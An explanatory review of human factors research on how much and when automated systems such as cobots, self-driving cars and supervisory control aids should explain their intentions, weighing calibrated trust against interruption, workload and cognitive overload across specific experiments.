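# How Much and When Autonomous Systems Should Explain Their Intentions: Calibrated Trust and Cognitive Overload

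## What is being balanced when a machine explains its intentions?

Automated cars, industrial robots and computer programs that give advice can report what they are doing, why, and what they will do next. A transparency message is anything that conveys this to a person, such as a dashboard icon, a spoken sentence, a line of light on the floor or a buzz in a wristband. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have tested such messages on military control displays, in driving simulators and beside robots. A person who knows what the machine is about to do can leave it alone when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. But taking in a message uses attention that the person usually needs for something else.

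Suppose a worker on an assembly line holds a metal panel in place while a cobot, a robot built to share a workspace with people, drills it. *Designing Intent* (Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar job as its working case. The cobot finishes one hole and is about to swing its arm past the worker's elbow to the far side. Without a signal, the worker has to watch the arm or guess its path from its first movement. A tone and a light on the side the arm will move to, given a second or two ahead, let the worker pull the elbow in and keep looking at the panel. If the light comes on at the wrong side, the worker can also stop the arm before it does damage.

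Each signal requires a small but real effort from the worker, who has to notice it, remember what it means and decide whether to respond, all with both hands full. Over several hundred holes in a shift, the rhythm of the job will make most of the signals redundant. A spoken sentence might last longer than the movement it announces. A tone that sounds while the worker is lining up an edge may spoil the alignment, and one that sounds after the arm has started moving is too late to prevent surprise and only adds noise.

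Here, an operator is a worker who supervises the machine, works beside it or can take over from it. A passenger is someone who rides in an automated vehicle and has no controls.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for what the operator stands to gain comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a machine's action or advice instead of checking or overriding it.

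Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who doubt their own skill are more inclined to hand over to the machine, while those with high self-confidence and little trust prefer manual control. A message can therefore change how much people say they trust a machine without changing how they use it, or the reverse, so an experiment cannot use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

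Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Over-trust, which exceeds the machine's abilities, leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators can also trust a machine less than its abilities warrant. This distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

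Lee and See add that trust should match a system's abilities for each function and at each moment, not only on average. A car may keep its lane well on a dry motorway and badly once snow covers the markings, so a driver whose trust stays at a middling level will be too wary on the dry road and too relaxed in the snow. Messages may be most useful here, because they can tell the operator about a change that would otherwise be discovered through a failure. Older experiments that Lee and See review offer some support for this. In those experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

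One item in their advice to designers is easy to forget when reading studies that report a rise in trust as a success: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida drew the same consequence for transparency. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) they wrote that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency as such, since a clear view of an unreliable machine ought to lower it. They also sorted the operator's decisions using signal detection theory, a way of scoring how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. The main cases are these:

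| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Proper use ("hit") | Disuse ("miss") |
| Machine is wrong | Misuse ("false alarm") | Proper disuse ("correct rejection") |

In this scheme, a "false alarm" means that the operator accepted bad advice, not that a warning went off for nothing. Chen and colleagues list another case, where the operator rightly overrides the machine but then does something else wrong. Explaining the machine's reasoning may do little to prevent that error, since the operator has already seen that the machine is wrong. The table also shows why a rise in acceptance proves little, because an operator who accepts everything scores every possible hit. Measuring calibration takes more than this, as a later section explains.

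### Three kinds of content

Chen and colleagues also proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which most later experiments use to describe what a message contains. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is in a changing scene, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. The SAT model describes what a machine must disclose about itself for an operator to have this awareness of the machine. It has three levels, illustrated here with a car that is about to brake.

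- **SAT level 1** covers the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. "Braking."
- **SAT level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account. "Braking because a parked van hides the crossing."
- **SAT level 3** covers the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty. "Will stop before the crossing; stopping distance uncertain on wet road."

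In Endsley's account, each level of awareness depends on the one below it. Chen and colleagues did not require a machine's messages to cover every level. They argued that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted result, not the reasons.

Studies do not always assign the levels in the same way. Chen and colleagues place a proposed action at level 1, whereas Chiossi and colleagues place a robot's announcement that it will assemble the left panel next at level 3, because it concerns the future. Two studies that both report a benefit from "level 3" may therefore have shown people different things, so it is safer to look at the wording or display each one used.

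*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) illustrates how the levels can look on a real screen. Its participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from an automated aid. The sparse display showed how much weight travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery carried in the choice. The full display added the environmental factors the aid had considered, such as rain, and their projected effect on each plan.

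The literature uses "transparency" both for what a machine displays and for what the operator understands from it. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of the interface. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, defines it as the operator's awareness of what the machine does and intends. If an operator never looks at a full and accurate screen, the machine is transparent only by the first definition.

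### Density and timing

Density is the information that reaches the operator per unit of time. It is a product:

*density = messages per minute × items of information in each message*

A car that announces ten events a minute with one fact each and a car that announces two events a minute with five facts each both have a density of ten items a minute. The first car interrupts the driver five times as often, while each of the second car's messages takes longer to read or hear and may still be running when the driver needs to look at the road. A designer can reduce the number of messages by not announcing routine events, and can reduce their content by leaving out the reasons. Most experiments vary either the number of messages or their content and hold the other fixed, so interpreting a finding that "more information" helped or hurt requires knowing which one increased.

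Nobody has settled what counts as one "item", and a screen that stays lit is also hard to measure because it delivers information only when the operator looks. Density still works well enough for comparing two versions of the same display, but much less well for comparing a factory light with a spoken sentence in a car.

Designers can time a message relative to the machine's next action or the operator's current task. A warning five seconds before the arm swings leaves time to move, while one thirty seconds before may be forgotten. But the same five-second warning that suits a worker waiting for the next panel disturbs one driving in a screw. The machine's schedule is already in its control system, so designers can fairly easily set how long before an action the warning comes. Fitting the message to the worker's task requires some estimate of what the worker is doing.

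The amount of detail in an explanation and its timing also constrain each other. Lee and See noted, from work on decision aids, that the amount of information must suit the time available to decide. An explanation with three reasons and a probability may help someone planning a vehicle's route but be useless to a driver with two seconds to brake.

### Workload and its measures

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory (what they can hold in mind at once) that current tasks take up. Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more than that capacity, and people then miss information or perform worse. A driver can therefore have a high workload without being overloaded, and still take in every message and drive well.

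Researchers measure workload in three main ways, each with a weakness that matters for reading the experiments.

The most common way to measure workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The researcher averages the six ratings, either equally or with weights set by asking people which factor mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. The method is cheap and does not disturb the task, but it relies on memory and gives one score for a whole stretch of work, so it can miss a brief overload. Because the score includes frustration, an irritating message can also raise it without taking much attention.

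A secondary task measures mental workload more directly. For example, participants might press a button whenever a small light comes on while they do the main job. Slow or missed presses indicate that the main job leaves little spare capacity. However, the extra task adds to the load, and participants may neglect the main job to do it well.

Pupil size can be used to measure mental effort from moment to moment, because the pupil widens slightly as effort increases. But the pupil responds far more strongly to light, so the method works best where the experimenter controls the brightness, which is hard to do in a car on a real road.

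Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on a display because operators would have more to read. They thought a machine could offset part of the rise by doing calculations for the operator, such as estimating a plan's chance of success. In the few early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, extra information did not seem to change reported workload. Yet operators in some of these studies performed worse with the added information, so unchanged workload ratings are poor evidence that it did no harm. In the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people reported lower workload with the full display. A long message is therefore not always a burden if it saves the operator from having to search for information.

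### Who has to watch

The value of a message depends on what the person would do with it. For cars, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) provides a standard vocabulary for describing the person's role. It distinguishes six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, which matter here only insofar as they define that role.

At Levels 0 to 2, the person drives and must monitor the road, even when the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety agency, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." A message at Level 2 competes with the road for the driver's visual attention, but it can also alert the driver to something the car is handling badly.

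At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Safety depends on that request, and it is an open question whether earlier messages better prepare the person for it or lead them to ignore the display.

A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its limits, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. A message may still reassure or irritate the people on board, but it cannot help a passenger who has no controls take over. An experiment whose participants only ride can therefore show whether announcements are pleasant, but it provides little evidence about whether they make a supervising driver safer.

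The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, and describes the person's expected role, so a Level 2 driver who watches a film is still the driver. Companies are working on systems at both ends of the range. In December, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* on a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip, where people only ride, and a Ford hands-free system intended for a $28,350 electric pickup. The term "hands-free" does not fully define the driver's role, because it does not specify whether the driver must watch the road. Factories have no equally familiar scale, but a worker within reach of a cobot's arm is always an operator in the sense used here and must keep out of its way.

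### The claim to be tested

Chiossi and colleagues, among others, warn that excessive or badly timed messages can overload people and lead to distraction, annoyance or even distrust. This warning groups together three outcomes that can occur separately, though it is plausible enough that designers might act on it without asking for proof.

Distraction, annoyance and distrust each need their own evidence. Distraction is a loss of attention to the task. It shows in glances away from the road, slower reactions and errors, and people may not notice it in themselves. Annoyance is a feeling, which people can report and which may lead them to switch the messages off. A driver can find a car's messages annoying and still miss nothing on the road and trust the car completely. Distrust, in Lee and See's sense, is trust that falls below what the machine can do, so a drop in trust ratings does not establish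 it without a measure of the machine's capability. If the messages revealed real weaknesses, the drop may be the effect they were meant to have.

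## How can an extra message do harm?

A message takes time and attention even when the operator doesn't act on it. It can also interrupt a task at a bad moment, add to a habit of ignoring messages, make the operator think nobody needs to watch, or reveal details that make the operator doubt the machine. These problems need different remedies. For example, shortening a message helps an operator who has little attention to spare, but does little for one who habitually ignores messages.

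### Competition for attention

Psychologists once treated attention as a single pool of mental effort that every task drew from. If that were right, a spoken message and a written one of equal difficulty would disturb a driver equally. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), explains why this picture proved too simple. An analysis of more than fifty studies of people doing two tasks at once pointed to several partly separate resources. In the model that grew out of it, two tasks interfere less when they differ in any of four respects:

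- the stage of processing: perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action
- the code: spatial or verbal
- the sense: sight or hearing
- the visual channel: focal vision, which people use to read text and recognize symbols, or ambient vision, which covers the whole field of view and helps them keep their lane

Reading a line of dashboard text competes directly with looking for hazards, since both need focal vision. A spoken sentence leaves the driver's eyes on the road, and understanding it takes little of the spatial judgement that steering requires. Speech still interferes somewhat with watching the road, because hearing and sight share some perceptual resources. A driver who is reading a road sign while listening to a spoken message also has two sets of words to process.

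A simple version of the model scores total interference between two tasks from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair gets up to 4 more points for the resources they share. Replacing text with speech lowers the points for sharing but doesn't change the points for difficulty. In a driving simulator with three kinds of road and three ways of presenting a second task, a slightly modified score accounted for 98% of the variance in drivers' responses to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variance in the second task. Those percentages are less exact than they appear because there were only nine conditions to fit.

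The model's score did not predict lane keeping. Wickens says this was because that version of the model left out ambient vision and because drivers prioritized steering over other things. An experiment that measures only lane keeping could therefore miss the harm a message does to drivers' reactions.

The theory matters most when a driver is overloaded. Before that point, a message uses spare capacity, but performance may look normal until something unexpected happens. The model can rank two displays, but it cannot predict the point at which a given driver will become overloaded.

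A spoken message can disrupt a manual task more than a visual one does, although designers often conclude from this work that messages should be spoken. *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, 2005) tested 36 students who used a joystick to follow a moving target, a stand-in for steering, and repeated phone numbers they heard or saw. They responded faster to spoken numbers (0.62 seconds) than to numbers shown next to the target (0.90 seconds), but their tracking error was 10% larger with speech. The extra error did not grow with longer numbers, which suggests that the sudden onset of the sound pulled attention away, rather than the effort of rehearsing digits. When the visual display was 15 degrees or more from the target, speech was better for both tasks. So speech may be a good replacement for a screen low on the centre console, but a poor one for a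 short text projected near the driver's line of sight.

### Leaving a task and returning to it

A message competes with the task for the operator's attention while it lasts. The interruption can also delay the operator after it ends, because they have to remember where they were in the task.

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short computer tasks such as adding numbers, counting words and answering questions about a passage. Occasionally, a news summary or a stock-market decision also appeared. For half the participants, it covered the screen about halfway through a task, and for the rest, it came between tasks. Both groups did the same total amount of work.

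Participants took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted tasks in the same session, with the largest delays in adding and counting. Presenting the extra item between tasks didn't slow them down. Annoyance was 31% to 106% higher in the interrupted group, depending on the task, and anxiety rose about twice as much over the session as it did in the other group. The interrupted group also made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one for the others.

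Those errors were no more common on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people held some attention in reserve because they expected to be interrupted. If so, a system that sends frequent messages could do harm even between them, and a researcher who looked only at the seconds after each message would miss it.

Interruptions are less disruptive at task boundaries. The usual explanation is that finishing a task frees the attention it was using before the person starts the next one. Bailey and Konstan say that delaying an interruption by "just a few seconds" can remove much of the disruption, but the delay in their own tasks would often have been longer. Those tasks took between 15 and 46 seconds on average without interruption, so an interruption that arrived halfway through would have had to wait roughly 8 to 23 seconds for the boundary. That delay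 is acceptable for an office notification but too long for a warning that an arm is about to swing.

The extra items in that experiment took around 20 seconds, far longer than most transparency messages take. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested much shorter interruptions. In the study, 300 students repeated seven steps in a fixed order, which they remembered using the word UNRAVEL. Occasionally they had to stop and type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students picked the wrong next step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Students lost their place in the sequence but were no worse at carrying out the step they picked, and the effect was gone by the following step.

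A spoken message lasts about as long as these interruptions. Listening may disturb people less than typing, so we should not assume the same doubling and tripling for a cobot's announcements. But a worker who has to fit six screws in a set order faces the same kind of risk, and a skipped screw may go unnoticed.

Skilled people also make more errors when they are interrupted. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) reviews an experiment in which airline pilots flew descents and approaches in a simulator. Their procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when air traffic control interrupted with instructions. The same review describes work in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks, apparently because people concentrated harder, and worsened it on demanding ones. A message that disturbs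 a driver in city traffic might help the same driver stay alert on an empty motorway.

McFarlane and Latorella distinguish four ways of timing an interruption. A machine can deliver a message immediately, signal that one is waiting and let the person choose when to deal with it, have software pick a suitable moment, or hold all messages until a fixed time. Only immediate delivery is sure to reach the operator before a fast-moving machine acts. The other options suit information that will still be useful later.

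*Illustration: a time budget.* The total cost can be estimated if each message takes a known time to hear and to recover from:

*share of time used = messages per minute × (seconds to hear + seconds to recover) ÷ 60*

Suppose a message takes 2.5 seconds to hear and 1.5 seconds to recover from. Three messages a minute then use 12 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. Ten messages use 40 seconds, or 67%. If those ten are evenly spaced, the operator has only two free seconds at a time, which is too short for many tasks.

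Merging messages saves some of this time. Five messages a minute, each twice as long, take the same total time to hear as the original ten, but they use only 54% of the operator's time because the operator has to recover only five times. The formula is based on other work stopping completely while the operator listens. Since people can partly listen and look at once, it probably overstates how much simple spoken messages disrupt that work, though it leaves out any disruption from waiting for the next one.

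McFarlane and Latorella report that during a 1996 exercise with the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the operators who identified aircraft and other radar contacts received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90% of the alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds each to review. The rest required action and took 30 to 60 seconds each. An alert therefore took 7.5 to 15 seconds on average, or 65% to 130% of the time available. At the upper end, an operator who did nothing but handle alerts would still fall behind. McFarlane and Latorella warn that under high stress, operators might stop using the alert tool altogether and miss the important alerts too.

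### When few messages need a response

When most messages prove useless, an operator may start to ignore all of them, including the useful ones. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings if hazards are rare. If only one moment in a thousand is dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of hazards and wrongly reports a hazard in 2% of safe moments will produce about twenty false warnings for every true one. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false warnings but also cause the detector to miss more hazards.

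Suppose a machine gives three messages a minute, each takes the operator four seconds, and one in twenty needs a response. In an hour, the operator hears 180 messages, spends 12 minutes on them and finds nine that need a response. Ignoring every message saves those 12 minutes, or 80 seconds for each of the nine, but risks missing all nine. That may be reasonable if the nine concern an empty parts tray, but it is a terrible choice if any of them concerns a hand in the path of the machine's arm. An expected-value calculation would make this difference explicit.

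In laboratory studies, when half or fewer of the alarms were valid, most participants left many unanswered. This effect shrank sharply when they could check whether an alarm was genuine. False alarms mainly make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds, whereas hazards the machine misses give them a reason to keep checking while it is silent.

Evidence from real work is less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts that aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Across five facilities, they found no tendency for those with more false alerts to have more missing or late responses to true ones, which would be expected if controllers had learned to disregard the system. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

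These controllers could check an alert against their own view of the traffic. A driver who has looked away, or a worker with both hands inside a car door, may have no comparable check. A false-alert rate of 47% is also far below 95%. The field result shows that false alerts need not destroy a warning's value, but not how many an operator will tolerate.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), on air traffic control in West Africa, describes how controllers may come to disregard a system's other alarms if they use the same sound as its frequent false conflict alerts. Similarly, people working with a cobot that uses one tone for both routine moves and emergencies could learn to ignore the emergency signal.

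Unlike false alarms, routine transparency messages such as "Slowing for the junction" are usually true, even though the driver need not act on them. Hearing one fifty times may teach the driver not to listen, but it gives no reason to think that the car drives badly. Most cry-wolf research concerns warnings that were wrong, so it is weaker evidence that accurate but unnecessary messages will cause distrust.

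### Passivity

The message "Braking for pedestrian" reports one thing the car has detected, but a driver may assume the car has detected everything else too and stop looking. Koo and colleagues, who ran a driving experiment on message content, suggested that such announcements might make drivers passive. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the harm done by interruptions.

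An experiment in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) shows why passivity is hard to establish. It used data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. When the robot recommended heavy armour, people nearly always agreed, which the researchers describe as over-trust.

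Participants may have followed that recommendation because of the payoffs rather than out of passivity. They lost 7 seconds by following it and would have lost 17 on average by rejecting it, because gunmen were present in 70% of such cases. They did not know the robot's accuracy, but they knew how unequal the penalties were. Going along with a fallible machine is not passivity if people would lose more time by checking or refusing. To demonstrate passivity, an experiment has to show that a message made people stop checking when a check would have been worthwhile.

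### Doubt

Further details can also lower trust, because they expose errors or the person cannot make sense of them. As evidence, designers often cite Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), an experiment with 103 people in an online course who marked one another's essays. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for harsh, easy and inaccurate markers. A third, high-transparency group got this explanation plus the individual marks and the adjustments made to them.

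Among students whose grade was clearly below the one they had given themselves, average trust on a scale from 0 to 6 was 3.02 with low transparency, 3.72 with medium and 2.77 with high. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures shown with high transparency may have confused these students or drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing result. Transparency had no overall effect across all students.

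This is weak evidence for a general rule that medium transparency is best. The 103 students were spread over six combinations of condition and outcome, about 17 in each. The trust score averaged answers about fairness, accuracy, trust in fellow students and understanding of the grading, so confusion about the grading would lower it directly. Medium transparency also closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied students partly because satisfied students reported less trust with medium transparency than with low (3.70 against 4.18). The students also had no system to supervise, no second task and no chance to prevent an accident.

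In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 participants rode as passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator and heard spoken explanations. Some were vague, such as "vehicle ahead on my lane", and others were specific enough to reveal when the car had misidentified something. With specific explanations, passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the car made many recognition errors than when it made few. The researchers had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding the errors, but found no significant difference between vague and specific ones.

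Whether this anxiety counts as harm depends on the errors. If a car mistakes a van for a bus and brakes correctly for either, hearing "bus" may frighten a passenger for no good reason. If the car often fails to recognize cyclists, alarm is the right response, but passengers couldn't act on the information as an operator could.

Akash and colleagues saw a similar shift in their search task. The robot's fullest display added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could inspect for themselves. In most situations this display was the most likely to move people from high to low trust, and it was also the most likely to keep their workload high. The researchers regard the loss of trust as useful because the images helped people catch bad advice. However, they inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot, so they actually measured reliance.

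### A theory of lost control

The phrase "transparency paradox" also appears in a theory that has little to do with trust. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that explanations lead people to question their own judgement. This uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control over the decision, until they stop using the machine's help. In the model, the sense of control grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on the amount of information, *I*, with random fluctuations on top:

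*rate = 0.10 − 0.05 I − 0.01 I²*

The rate is positive at low levels of information and turns negative above about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, the average simulated user gives up after about 25 minutes. Users with more working memory last longer. Under the model's recommended policy, the system provides information only while the user's sense of control is high and little information has accumulated.

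Margondai and Mouloua chose the model's parameter values with earlier findings in mind, without fitting the model to any human data. They then simulated the equations thousands of times and compared the results with formulas derived from the same equations. This comparison can catch algebra mistakes, but it cannot show that the equations describe how people behave. Margondai and Mouloua had an experiment under way when they wrote the paper.

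The model also assumes that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases, so it is not evidence for that pattern. With the values printed in the paper, the assumed quality curve peaks near 3.5, but the paper reports a peak at 2.0. For now, the theory consists of hypotheses about when people will give up on a machine's explanations, and its numbers are not a sound basis for setting a message limit.

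### Distraction, annoyance or distrust?

The mechanisms would likely cause different combinations of the harms that Chiossi and colleagues group together. There is direct evidence for some of these effects, such as annoyance at interruptions, while others are inferred from how the mechanisms work.

| Mechanism | Distraction | Annoyance | Distrust | Most likely when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | Possibly, through extra effort | No | Message and task need the same resources |
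| Interruption | Yes, including after the message ends | Yes | No | The message arrives in mid-task |
| Cry wolf | At first, until people stop listening | Yes | Yes, if the messages are false | Few messages need a response |
| Passivity | No, but people watch less | No | No, trust becomes too high | Messages imply that all is in hand |
| Doubt | If people stop to puzzle over details | Possibly | Yes, if trust falls below what the machine deserves | Details are confusing or expose trivial errors |

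Only the cry-wolf effect and doubt lead directly to distrust. A car that interrupts constantly but accurately would probably irritate its driver and slow the driver's reactions, but not seem less competent. Passivity causes none of the three harms in the warning, and it could easily look like a success in questionnaires, with drivers reporting calm, low workload and high trust.

Experiments can separate some of these mechanisms by changing one feature at a time. Moving the same messages from mid-task to task boundaries tests for interruption, and replacing text with speech tests for competition. Cutting the number of messages cannot separate the mechanisms, because it reduces the load, the interruptions and the share of useless messages at once.

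## Does fuller information overload people who supervise automation?

In supervisory control, a machine acts or proposes an action, and a person monitors, approves or corrects it. Researchers have simulated this work for uncrewed vehicles, nuclear control rooms, ships and cockpits. They keep the automation the same and vary how much of its reasoning appears on the operator's display, usually without changing the number of messages. If fuller information overloads operators, those with the fullest display should accept more bad advice, take longer or neglect their other tasks.

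### One task, step by step

A recent example comes from the University of Western Australia, where Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose vehicles for 120 missions. Each mission went as follows:

1. A map showed two uncrewed vehicles, their paths to a search area, and scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Lower scores were better.
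2. Percentages showed how much each score mattered for this mission.
3. Symbols marked obstacles such as traffic. An obstacle changed a vehicle's score only if it lay on that vehicle's path.
4. The student had 60 seconds to pick the better vehicle. In half of the missions, the system recommended one.
5. The student then learned whether the choice was right.

One group saw nothing more. A medium-detail group also saw bars showing the final scores the system had calculated for each vehicle. A high-detail group saw the bars and how the system had calculated the scores, with a symbol for each obstacle it had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted.

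Suppose a vehicle has a travel-time score of 6 and traffic on its path adds 3, but the system leaves out the traffic. The medium display shows a bar at 6, and the student has to redo the sum to find the error. On the high display, the traffic symbol is missing above the bar, so the student may spot the error at a glance.

| Display | Time for a correct decision | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
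| No added information | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Final scores and calculation | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Students found the display that gave only part of the explanation the most demanding. If more information simply overloaded people, the fullest display would have been the most demanding. Both groups with added information also had to judge after each mission whether it was accurate, so some of the extra time probably went on checking rather than reading.

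The system recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. Students who had both a recommendation and added information chose correctly in 91% of missions, about half a standard deviation better than those with only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ reliably between medium and high detail. Without a recommendation, the added information did not improve choices, although students were slightly better at judging whether it was accurate (94% against 93%).

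### Reasons and uncertainty

Bhaskara describes a similar task used by Mercado and colleagues (2016). Participants directed uncrewed vehicles to defend a base, and a computer agent recommended one of two plans. The basic display showed which vehicles would be used and what they would do. A fuller display added the reasons for the recommendation, such as speed and coverage, and the fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

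| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Stating the uncertainty helped people reject bad plans without making them reject more good ones. Reported workload and decision time did not change. People trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but their trust in its analysis of information stayed the same.

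Stowers and colleagues used a comparable vehicle task and presented predicted outcomes and uncertainty as separate steps. In their first report, from 2016, participants accepted good advice most often with the fullest display, but they also rated it the least usable. The report lacks the statistics needed to tell whether either difference was more than chance.

Bhaskara concluded from the early experiments that too much information may overwhelm operators, but some of the evidence for this is thin. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016), people who watched a robotic squad member understood its reasoning better when they could see its predicted outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their understanding further, but it did not significantly reduce it either, so this result does not show overload.

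### When an extra line made things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides a clearer case of harm. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. They also answered messages from command and looked out for threats. Wright and colleagues studied complacency, which here means accepting the agent's advice without checking it properly.

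The shortest message only recommended a change to the convoy's path. A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the message included the reason, but adding the report's age removed this benefit. Participants reported about the same workload with all three messages.

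An hour-old report of fog leaves the operator guessing whether the fog has cleared, and Wright and colleagues attribute the return of complacency to this ambiguity. The report adds only a few words, which can hardly fill anyone's working memory. But the experiment can't fully separate ambiguity from length, because the longest message was also the ambiguous one. Testing a message of the same length with a clear addition, such as "fog expected to last all day", would separate them.

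Participants made the fewest wrong acceptances when the message included the reason, but they rated that message less usable than either of the others. A designer who relied on their ratings would have rejected it.

In a second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route, so participants could compare the routes for themselves. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. This suggests that reasons help most when operators cannot otherwise see the evidence behind a recommendation.

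### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. New displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and crews also received spoken and visual reports of what the automation was doing. Crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex.

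In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including starting the plant from cold. Extra displays listed what it had done, what it was doing and what it would do next. These displays did not help crews reach their goals, and crews rated their workload the same with and without them. Crews with the extra displays also detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less often, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review that covers these experiments.

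This harm did not show up in the workload ratings. The crews may have spent time on the extra displays when they needed to attend to the plant, or they may have concluded from the displays that the automation was handling everything. We also can't tell whether the type of automation or the separate displays made the difference, because both changed between the experiments.

### A cockpit experiment with contradictory figures

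*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, makes the most direct recent claim that transparency raises workload. In the study, 24 Army aviators had to do four tasks at once on a computer: respond to lights within five seconds, keep a drifting circle on a target, balance fuel between tanks, and change radio settings when they heard their call sign.

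When a model estimated that the aviator had too much to do, automation took over one of the tasks or suggested doing so. The automation performed the tasks about as well as a novice. In the "opaque" version, aviators saw only the switches that turned automation on or off for each task. The "transparent" version added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. The panel also gave aviators some control over how the automation made its decisions, so the two versions differed in controls as well as information.

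Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and concluded that the panel raised it (p = .002). They recommend leaving such displays off by default in demanding phases of flight. Yet the aviators' own NASA-TLX ratings averaged between 60 and 62 in every condition. The combined result came mainly from two measures of performance, which the report says got worse with the panel. The averages printed in the same report point the other way:

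| Measure (higher is better) | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at combining tasks | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 64–67 | 67–68 |
| Foreseeing what comes next | 0.21–0.36 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70–0.85 | 0.57–0.82 |

Each range covers the two ways of handing over a task. Only the last row fits the report's conclusion that the panel did harm. A sign error might explain the contradiction. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, but the technique they used to combine measures can produce a composite in which higher numbers mean less workload. Until they explain the contradiction, the experiment is not good evidence that the panel overloaded anyone.

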